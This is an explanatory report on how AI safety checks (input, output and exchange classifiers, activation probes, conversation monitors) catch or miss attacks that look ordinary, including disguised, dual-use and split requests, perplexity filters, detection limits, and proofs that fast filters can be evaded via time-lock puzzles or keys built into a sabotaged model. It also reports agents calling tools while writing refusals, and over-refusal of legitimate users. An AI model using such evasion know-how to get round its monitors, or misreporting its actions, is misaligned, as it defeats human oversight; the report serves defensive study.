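# Input filters, output filters and conversation monitors when attacks look like ordinary requests

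## Where a safety check can sit, and three ways an attack can look ordinary

Language models are programs that generate text in reply to a request. A model that can explain chemistry or repair software can also help someone make a poison or break into a network, so the companies that offer these models to the public add automatic safety checks. Each check is a separate program that reads the request going into the model or the reply coming out, and can stop the exchange. Most checks are classifiers, usually smaller models that score how likely a text is to be harmful.

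The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such external safeguards "a second line of defence", behind the training a developer gives the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes checks on requests and replies as standard for frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

An obvious attack is easier for a safety check to catch than a harmful request that looks like something a student or programmer might type on any working day. Whether a check can catch such a request depends on what text is available to it, which depends on where the check sits between the request and the reply.

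### The route of one request

When a user types a question into a chatbot, an input classifier scores the request before or while the model answers. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, treats this as an admission decision, accepting or rejecting the request before any further processing. The text being checked may include more than the user's own words. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a block.

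A block at the input stage prevents all of the harm, because the user has received nothing yet. However, an input classifier has to estimate from the request alone what the model would write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an operator can limit the delay by running the classifier alongside the main model and discarding the answer if the classifier flags the request.

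Checks can also run while the model writes its reply, which it does one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some checks read the partial text. Others, called activation probes, are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. OpenAI served two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer midway. Many products show text as it is generated, so a stop cuts off the rest of the reply but doesn't remove what is already on the screen. Anthropic's billing rules account for this by charging customers for the tokens delivered before a midstream block.

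A final check can release or block the completed reply. This may be an output classifier, which scores the reply without seeing the request, or an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request and its context. Either can prevent the harm entirely if the operator holds the reply back until the score arrives. OpenAI describes a simple version in its image generator, where a monitor checks the input text and images, blocks generation if they break the rules, and then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Holding back a picture is easy because the user is waiting for the whole of it anyway, but the wait is a real drawback for a long written answer.

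After a reply is delivered, a check can only examine the record of it. Companies search their logs for misuse, and OpenAI says it has automated systems that compare conversations to find signs of misuse too faint to notice in a single exchange. A company can respond by closing an account or improving a classifier, but it cannot take back the reply. This matters more when the model works as an agent, calling tools to send email or run code. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall once it has been sent out.

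A conversation monitor assesses all turns so far together, including tool calls, and is not tied to any one of these stages. An operator can run it between turns, in time to intervene, or later on stored logs.

The application around a filter decides how to act on these scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input classifier with open weights, returns a score, and the application may then block the request, ask the user for clarification, pass the request to a larger model or send it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research laboratory can therefore use the same classifier but respond differently to the same score.

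### Refusals that come from the model itself

When a user reads "I can't help with that", the refusal usually comes from the model itself rather than a separate classifier. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and the model writes a refusal as text, like any other reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes three cases. When the model itself refuses, the program receives an ordinary text response. When a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with a marker that gives refusal as the reason for stopping. Input that fails basic validation produces an error code.

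A model's refusal training and an external check can fail separately. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers what its training should make it refuse. A prompt that does this may still be caught by a classifier that a different team trained on different data. The operator can also revise an external check without retraining the model, and *SAFESHIELD* bases its design on this advantage.

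Trained refusals have improved, though unevenly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up the training with system-level classifiers and later detection to deal with the rest. Refusal rates vary widely among smaller models. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 jailbreak prompts, most from public sources, on six models that anyone can download and run. With no external defence, four of the models refused every prompt, one complied with 24 and another with 56. People who run such models on their own machines must rely on these refusals alone unless they add their own checks.

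### What an ordinary-looking attack hides

An attack can look ordinary for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The text a safety check examines may not show what the reply contains, what the user intends, or how one request connects to the next.

A *disguised request* looks harmless but leads the model to produce plainly harmful content. For example, a user might ask the model to write out the solution to a word puzzle with innocent clues, where the solution is a string of abuse. An input classifier would have to solve the puzzle to detect the abuse, whereas an output classifier receives it in plain text.

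Attackers can respond to that by having the model disguise the reply as well. Anthropic reports that testers of its earlier classifiers got models to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with those of harmless things. The reply then looks suspicious only when read alongside the request that set up the code, which is a reason to use an exchange classifier.

With a *dual-use request*, the wording and the best answer are the same for a legitimate and a malicious user. For example, a trainee in a bank's fraud department and a fraudster may both ask which features of a payment make a bank suspicious. The user's purpose appears in neither the request nor the reply. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that identical text cannot by itself reveal a difference in intent. Human judgement does not settle the matter either. In the paper's user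 study, the share of answers leaning towards refusal ranged from 12.6% for a request connected with gaslighting to 72.6% for one connected with pornography.

Asking users what they want the answer for gives weak evidence. *Magnet* (2026), which presents a method for detecting misuse across sessions, explains that anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. Better evidence has to come from outside the text. In security testing, professionals do much of what attackers do, and Anthropic says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. No classifier can determine either fact from a sentence, but a company can try to establish both about an account.

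Errors in either direction also hurt people. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what users ask about these subjects, found requests for defensive help, such as judging whether a web address is safe, alongside requests for malicious code. A model that refuses too readily fails to help people who are trying to protect themselves.

A *split request* is a harmful goal divided into parts, each of which is harmless alone. For example, a student who may not use AI on a take-home exam might ask for an explanation of the topic, later for a sample outline, and then for help with one paragraph at a time. Any of these requests could come from someone revising honestly, but together they produce the exam paper. Each request openly states what the student wants, but none shows how the parts are linked.

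Splitting an attack into parts works against trained refusals as well as checks. When Pratap and colleagues spread attacks over four turns, the four models that had refused all of the single-message prompts complied in 5% to 75.7% of conversations, even with a conversation monitor running. Real attacks can be split further, and the harmful tasks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. A monitor that reads the whole conversation at least has access to all the parts. If the user spreads them over several sessions, the operator has to link the sessions first.

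The categories can overlap. An attacker can disguise one part of a split request, or split a goal into parts that are each dual-use. Anthropic also describes attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble it. This is a disguised request rather than a split one because all the fragments arrive in one message, so an operator does not need a longer history to catch it.

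The hidden content of a disguised request usually becomes visible in the reply. The link between the parts of a split request becomes visible with more of the conversation history. The purpose behind a dual-use request may never appear in the text, and a more accurate classifier does not change that.

### Detection, false alarms and the gibberish filter

A check's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* reports a filter that reads only the request and blocks many of the paper's attacks, but gives no false-positive rate for it, so the filter's effect on honest users is unknown.

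An early and very simple check makes a good worked example. Some of the best-known attacks of 2023 added a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. A computer program had searched for the string, token by token, until the model stopped refusing. The result worked, but it looked like nothing a person would write, and a perplexity filter exploits exactly that. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

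PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of the gibberish strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter with five models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One version checked the text in windows of ten tokens and flagged a prompt if any window was too improbable. Its average results, scaled to 1,000 prompts of each kind, are below.

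| Prompts | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a gibberish attack string | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 ordinary instructions | 89 | 911 |

The detection rate is 1,000 out of 1,000, or 100%, and the false-positive rate is 89 out of 1,000, or 8.9%. A simpler version that scored the whole prompt flagged 6.3% of the ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered false-positive rates this high untenable for a filter that discards what it flags, but thought the filter could be used to trigger further checks. Half of the prompts in the table are attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, would be far lower there.

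Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the check flags an item. Raising it lets through more ordinary prompts but also more attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* set the threshold of a perplexity filter so that only 1% of harmless items triggered it. The filter then detected 68.75% of attacks on one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 model and 75% on another. These attacks hid instructions in emails, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Jain and colleagues, but they show how many attacks a filter can miss when its false-positive rate is kept tolerable. Because of this trade-off, Pramod and colleagues report a monitor's detection rate with its false-positive rate held below 10%.

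Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every one of those requests passed the filter. The filter detected strange text, whether or not it was harmful. That was enough against the gibberish attacks of the time, and the filter was hard to evade. When the researchers made the attack program search for strings that were probable as well as effective, only about 20% of its attempts got past the windowed filter, and pushing further towards fluent text made the attack stop working.

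Role-plays and hypothetical scenarios are written in fluent sentences, so a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, is likely to miss them. Pratap and colleagues ran such a filter on prompts of this kind at five thresholds, and it flagged none of the 3,000 records. Those records come from only 100 prompts, repeated across models and thresholds, but the result is still convincing because even the strictest threshold caught nothing. To catch fluent attacks, an input check has to judge what a request means.

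## Input classifiers: judging the request before the model answers

An input classifier that judges meaning is usually a language model retrained to label requests instead of answering them. Developers train it on many requests labeled harmful or harmless, and it learns to predict the label for requests it has not seen. The choice of examples matters because a classifier trained without examples of a certain kind of harmless request may well flag requests of that kind.

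### How developers build one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. The team began by writing a list of rules, which it called a constitution, for what content is permitted and what is restricted. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled substances. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests for every category in the rules. The team had these requests paraphrased, translated and combined with known jailbreak techniques, added large pools of harmless requests, and trained a language model on the combined set.

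The input classifier also learned to block requests that set up a code for the reply, since the output classifier would have missed the coded answer.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for the two classifiers. They tried many combinations and kept the one that detected the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 5% of single-message requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another was a 5% rise on a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

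Many of those mistakes come from vocabulary. A fire investigator and an arsonist may both write about accelerants and ignition points, and a classifier trained on these words only in harmful examples will flag the investigator too. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore pairs each harmful category with a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the user's goal. These counterparts make up 48% of its 1.26 million examples, harmful requests 35%, and everyday harmless requests 17%.

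The training data needs the everyday examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard model whose harmless training examples all contained an alarming word. The model gave near-maximum scores to 7–11% of ordinary WildChat prompts, so the threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and the detection rate fell to 40%. Adding everyday prompts to the training data fixed this.

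Small classifiers can judge requests reasonably well. Across seven public test sets, the smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. A version five times larger flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

### What acting first prevents

An input classifier that blocks a request before the main model starts prevents tool calls as well as the reply. This matters for agents, which may send a message or make a payment before writing any reply that an output filter could check.

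The text of the reply can also misrepresent what the agent did. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. A check of only the written answer would have counted these cases as good behavior. The tool could only read pages, so the calls did little damage, but the same mismatch would matter much more with a tool that moves money.

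Nawal and colleagues added a safety warning to the model's instructions and discouraged unsafe calls in the tool's description, but the models still called the tool for between 6% and 72% of the harmful requests. Stopping the calls was not enough either, because some models answered harmfully from what they already knew. Blocking the request prevents both the tool call and the harmful answer. An operator who runs the classifier in parallel with the main model to save time keeps this protection only by holding every tool call until the classifier returns its score.

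Sharma and colleagues measured how much an input classifier adds to trained refusals. They sampled prompts from a programme that paid outside testers to break the system, and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of one from an unrestricted model. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against trained refusals alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

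The prototype achieved these figures while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and let through even fewer of the attacks. But the testers had written their prompts against the older system, so the test was easier for the newer one.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that existing filters can often block most known jailbreaks, especially those designed only to get past the main model's refusals.

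An input classifier's drawback is that it has no reply to examine. The main model may refuse a plainly harmful request anyway, in which case blocking it prevents little. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows how much this can distort a filter's apparent value. The filter used a model's internal activations to score how harmful a request was. At a false-positive rate of 5.7%, it blocked 55% of plain harmful prompts and 35% of those wrapped in a jailbreak, but most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

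With no filter, 27% of the prompts in an entirely harmful set produced a harmful reply. When the filter blocked the highest-scoring half of the set, 42% of the remaining prompts did. Blocking half of the attacks therefore reduced harmful replies by less than a quarter, from 27 to 21 per 100 original prompts. When a different score, trained on which prompts had actually succeeded, was used to block half of the set, only 6.2% of the remaining prompts produced a harmful reply. The prompts did contain useful evidence about whether they would succeed, but the first score had learned to measure something else.

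### The most that any classifier can detect

Better training can improve a classifier only up to a limit, which depends on how much the text of harmful requests differs from that of harmless ones. Suppose people ask a chatbot only three different questions about banks. The shares below are invented.

| Question | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a bank flag a payment? | 60% | 70% |
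| How do banks check a new customer's identity? | 10% | 30% |
| How can I move money without my bank noticing? | 30% | 0% |

A classifier that flags only the third question catches 30% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. Flagging the first question as well raises the detection rate to 90% but the false-positive rate to 70%, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 30 points to 20. No choice of questions produces a gap larger than 30 points.

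That largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the two sets of requests. Write P(x) for the share of harmful requests that consist of exactly the text x, and Q(x) for the share of harmless requests that do. For a set of texts A, P(A) and Q(A) are the total shares. The distance is then

TV(P, Q) = max over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the bank example, the three differences are 10, 20 and 30 points. The distance is half their sum, which is 30 points, or 0.3. It ranges from 0, when both groups send the same texts equally often, to 1, when they have no text in common.

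The ceiling follows in one step. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts, F. Its detection rate is P(F) and its false-positive rate is Q(F). Since F is one of the sets over which the maximum runs, the gap between the two rates cannot exceed the maximum:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 31%, so at least 6,900 of 10,000 harmful requests get through. This limit applies however large or well trained the classifier is, and it also applies to a human reviewer who sees only the text.

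Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this bound for a different problem, telling machine-written text from human writing. They also show that the classifier with the largest gap flags a text whenever that text is more probable in one group than in the other. In the bank example, this means flagging only the third question. Nobody can build this ideal classifier for real requests, because nobody knows the true frequencies. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) notes that even estimating the distance from samples of text is extremely hard. It also shows that detecting 90% of one group with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89.

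The upper bound on detection can also be far higher than the rate the best possible test achieves. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on data privacy, computes the best possible test for two distributions whose distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bound allows a detection rate of 10.1%, but the best test reached only 0.22% to 0.24%. Filters for busy chatbots need very low false-positive rates, so operators should not use the bound to predict how many attacks a filter will detect.

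The distance between harmful and honest requests also varies, and an attacker can reduce it by copying the phrasing of honest users. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance approaches 1 as a detector collects more independent samples from the same source, provided the two sources differ at all. This is a mathematical reason to read more than one message, but it doesn't help if an attacker's messages are statistically the same as everyone else's.

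When the distance is zero, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate. If fraudsters and trainee fraud officers ask the first bank question equally often, a classifier that flags 40% of the fraudsters' questions must also flag 40% of the trainees', which is no better than flagging requests at random. This limit applies even to a classifier with unlimited computing power, unlike the cryptographic limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect.

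### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A filter that performs badly on ordinary-looking requests may have reached this ceiling, or its developers may have trained it on the wrong examples. An experiment in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) helps to tell the two apart. It used 450 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar phrasing. For example, one person might want to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while another wants to adapt it for an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one by hand.

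The classifiers in the main test were activation probes, which take little compute to run. Schwarz built one for each of five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from a public collection and 100 everyday instructions. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose which layer of the model to read and to set the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to the matched pairs.

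The study measures each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. On ordinary test data, where harmful and harmless requests were about different things, the five probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, their AUROCs were between 0.701 and 0.860.

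| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless twins blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

At these thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. For Mistral 7B the two rates were equal, so on these pairs its probe was no more useful than flagging requests at random.

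This did not show up on XSTest, a common safety benchmark. At the same thresholds, none of the probes blocked more than three of its 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so an operator who had tested only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless counterpart in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But requests arrive individually, and an operator has to apply one threshold to all of them. A harmless question about malware could easily score higher than a harmful question about something milder. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

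Other types of probe, trained on the same broad data, had the opposite problem. They missed many harmful requests, catching only 20% to 67%, but blocked at most 21% of the harmless twins. Results on the remaining 380 pairs, which Schwarz kept in three separate groups, were similar to those on the first 70.

### A gap in training

For three of the models, Schwarz also trained new classifiers on the matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 3.6% and 11.4%.

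The gap between a classifier's detection rate and its false-positive rate is 1 − 2e, where e is the average of its miss rate and false-positive rate. The new classifiers' error rates therefore correspond to gaps of about 77 to 93 points, compared with 1, 0 and 13 points for the original probes on the same three models. No classifier's gap can exceed the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless requests, so that distance must be roughly 0.77 or more for this set, allowing for the small sample, which is far above what the original probes achieved.

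The new classifiers read a different part of each model, so the training examples were not the only change. A simpler test in the same study better isolates the effect of those examples. Schwarz trained a classifier that used only the words of the request, not the model's activations. When trained on broad data, it had an AUROC of 0.535 on the 70 pairs, barely above chance, while a classifier of the same kind trained on matched pairs reached 0.955. Both classifiers had access to the words that separated the pairs, but the first had not learned to use them.

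A classifier trained on broad data can succeed by recognising topics, because most questions about malware in that data are harmful and most questions about recipes are not. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests had learned characteristic phrasings and trigger words, and performed poorly once the researchers controlled for these. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a detector based on a model's internal activity was good at separating harmful prompts from routine requests, but worse at separating them from harmless prompts on similar subjects.

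Training on matched examples is an obvious remedy. The harmless twins in HaloGuard's training data serve this purpose, though Schwarz did not test HaloGuard. The improvement also carried over to new material, with classifiers trained on the 70 pairs reaching an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other groups, which contain 120 and 217 pairs.

Better data can help even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted two further methods to a separate, carefully labelled collection of about 4,000 requests in 43 categories, and also used it to set their thresholds. The two methods caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the twins. That is a large improvement, but a filter that blocks at least one in eight legitimate requests on a sensitive topic would still frustrate professionals who work in that area.

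The pairs may be easier to separate than real requests. Language models wrote them and one person reviewed them, so the wording may still contain patterns that a trained classifier can pick up. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but considered the phrasing of the two requests similar in only 72% of the pairs. The result shows that a classifier can learn the distinction in this collection, but not what error rate an operator should expect in live traffic.

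### Similar requests and identical ones

Two requests can look almost the same and still be easy to tell apart. If every harmless request about opening a locked phone said "my own phone" and no harmful one did, that phrase would separate the two groups perfectly, and the total variation distance between them would be 1. The distance depends on how often both groups send exactly the same text, not on how similar their texts look.

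*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures this kind of closeness in a much larger set of harmful requests and harmless twins. Half of the pairs differ by seven words or fewer, and 15% by three or fewer. Some words appeared more often on one side. At one stage, pairs with "own" only in the harmless request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmful request by 14,815. For "never", the harmful side led by 13,896 pairs. The developers reduced both imbalances but did not eliminate them. A classifier trained on data with such imbalances could score well by looking for "own", and an attacker could defeat it by adding that word to a harmful request.

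Copying the harmless version of a request helps an attacker only if the answer also serves the harmful purpose. Such a request is dual-use, and training the classifier further will not help. The same is true of each part of a split request when the classifier reads one message at a time.

Attacks that only resemble ordinary requests often get past filters. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* tested eleven language models as filters and found average pass rates of about 50% to 75% for attack methods that produce ordinary-looking requests, compared with 0.2% to 16% for conspicuous ones. Without false-positive rates for the same filters, it is unclear whether they were performing about as well as filters can or were poorly suited to the task. In the paper's survey of 95 people, 66% said they had been refused when making a request they considered legitimate.

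Some real attacks also use requests identical to ordinary ones. Some companies try to copy a rival's model by collecting its answers through thousands of accounts, and Anthropic has reported campaigns that passed along real users' requests. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that such requests may be statistically the same as normal traffic, in which case no monitor that reads only the requests can detect them.

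Khilar also proves a version of the limit for cases where honest users only sometimes behave like the attackers. Suppose a group of honest accounts sends exactly the same kind of requests as a copying campaign in a fraction π of weeks. A monitor that raises a false alarm in at most a fraction α of weeks can detect the campaign with probability at most α/π. If honest look-alikes appear in one week out of ten and the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor will catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. If they appear every week, that limit drops to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

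## Proofs that efficient filters can fail

The total variation bound applies however much computing power a classifier has. A filter can also fail when harmful and honest requests do differ, if finding the difference takes more computation than the filter can do. Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser, Frauke Kreuter, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proved several such results in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, posted in July 2025. They presented a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It keeps the main theorems and adds experiments and a further reply to the objection that the models in the proofs are artificial.

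### Differences that are too expensive to find

Encryption shows how two groups of texts can differ almost completely in theory and still look the same to any real computer. A program that scrambles a known 1,000-bit message with a secret 128-bit key can produce at most 2¹²⁸ results, one per key, while there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. A random string almost never matches one of those results, so the total variation distance between scrambled messages and random strings is very close to 1. Someone with unlimited time could separate the two groups by trying every key, but no real computer can try 2¹²⁸ keys, and nobody knows a much faster method for a good cipher.

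Cryptographers call such groups computationally indistinguishable. The definition uses a test D, which can be any program that reads a text and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to pass it. The advantage of D in telling texts of type X from texts of type Y is

advantage(D) = |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, defines "efficient" and "negligible" using a security parameter λ, which is roughly the length of the key. An efficient test's size grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and a negligible advantage eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c.

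If X stands for harmful requests and Y for harmless ones, the advantage is the gap between a filter's detection rate and its false-positive rate. Computational indistinguishability limits this gap only for tests that run in a reasonable time, but the limit can be close to zero even when the total variation distance between X and Y is close to 1.

### Time-lock puzzles

The proof about filters needs a way to encrypt a message so that the main model can read it but the filter cannot, although neither has a key. Ordinary encryption would shut out both. The time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described in 1996, is suitable because it is quick to make but takes a long, predictable computation to solve, which can be set beyond the filter's limits but within the main model's.

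The maker picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a starting number r and a difficulty t. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

To compute it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does the same to each result, for t squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. The maker knows p and q, and can therefore take a shortcut by replacing the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

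In a toy puzzle with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, a solver who knows n = 55 but not its factors needs a million squarings. The maker, who knows the factors, divides 2^1,000,000 by 4 × 10 = 40, finds a remainder of 16, and computes 2¹⁶ mod 55 = 31, which takes a few dozen steps. Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

The theorem assumes that the solver has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers believe it because decades of work have not produced one. A large quantum computer could factor n and break this puzzle. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles on a problem they hope will resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues proved their theorem only for the 1996 puzzle and left extending it to other puzzles as an open question.

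### The theorem about prompts

The theorem concerns a filter that reads the prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its developers may train it on examples and may try prompts on the model, but once in use, the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must also accept most innocent prompts.

Ball and colleagues represent honest users by a program G that writes innocent prompts. They prove that for any G with enough variety in its prompts, and for any model M, there exist an attacker's program G′ and an altered model M′ with the following properties:

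- For each harmful request in a chosen set, G′ writes a prompt that makes M′ respond almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful request itself.
- On innocent prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves like M.
- If time-lock puzzles are secure, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

A filter with a small advantage is nearly useless against these prompts. If its advantage is at most 0.001, a filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches at most 1.1% of the attacks.

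The variety requirement matters because the prompt needs room for a puzzle. If n is 2,000 bits long, the starting number r is about as long, so the prompt must contain more than 2,000 bits of unpredictable choices. A one-line question has far fewer. If honest users sent only the three bank questions from the earlier example, an attacker would have nowhere to hide a puzzle, and an operator could approve those three questions and reject everything else.

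A filter is "much faster" than the model, in the theorem's sense, if it uses fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model spends on each token and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If t is 10¹² and ε is 0.5, for example, the limit is about a million steps. A guard model that uses a hundredth as many steps as the main model would use 10¹⁰, so with that exponent the theorem would not cover it. Ball and colleagues argue that the required gap in speed is realistic because guard models are small. They cite Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, as far smaller than models such as GPT-5. But a difference in size does not establish that the gap in speed is as wide as the proof requires.

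### How the proof works

Writing a prompt involves many choices between words that would do equally well. An innocent writer can make these choices at random. The attacker in the proof makes them using a string of bits that looks random but contains a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, which the puzzle's solution decrypts. The resulting prompt looks like any other because its word choices appear as random as an innocent writer's.

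The model M′ can recover the string from the words, take the time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. The filter has the same text and could follow the same procedure, but it has to return a decision long before it could solve the puzzle. It also can't detect that a puzzle is present. If a fast filter could flag the attacker's prompts more often than innocent ones, someone could use it to tell puzzle strings from random strings faster than the puzzle's security assumption allows. Much of the paper's technical work goes into making the puzzle look random and the string recoverable from the text.

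G′ runs in about the same time as G, and the attacker needs no secret agreement with the model, so any user could trigger the harmful behaviour.

In this report's terms, the attack is a disguised request. The model replies in plain language with whatever M would have written for the harmful request, so an output classifier that recognises such a reply can still block it. The theorem therefore shows that an input classifier can fail when used alone, but it doesn't establish how well a system that checks both inputs and outputs would do.

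### Stronger results for a cooperating model

The time-lock theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Two variants do, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

| What the attacker has | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| A secret key shared with the model | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
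| The model's public key, which the filter also has | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Assuming that such functions exist is weaker than assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attacker can encrypt the harmful request and hide the result in a prompt, and the model can decrypt it with the same key. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The model holds the private key, so the public key does not help the filter. Extra computing time does not help either, because breaking the encryption would take an impossible amount.

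These variants require someone to build the key and the decryption routine into the model, so they are relevant to a company worried that an insider or a supplier has sabotaged a model, but much less so to one worried about ordinary users. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* acknowledges that such settings "may be uncommon nowadays", and the revised version moves both variants to an appendix.

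### Filters that read the answer

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call output filters, which this report calls exchange classifiers because they receive both the prompt and the answer. The theorem allows the filter to run longer than the model, which makes the result stronger than the main theorem about prompts.

Stating the result requires a definition of harm that does not depend on the filter's judgment. The paper uses a harmfulness oracle H, a function that gives each output a score of zero if it is harmless and a higher score the more harm it does. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H while running, though both may have learned from examples of its scores. The paper describes H as the environment "evaluating" the output, which in effect means the score is known only after the output has had its consequences.

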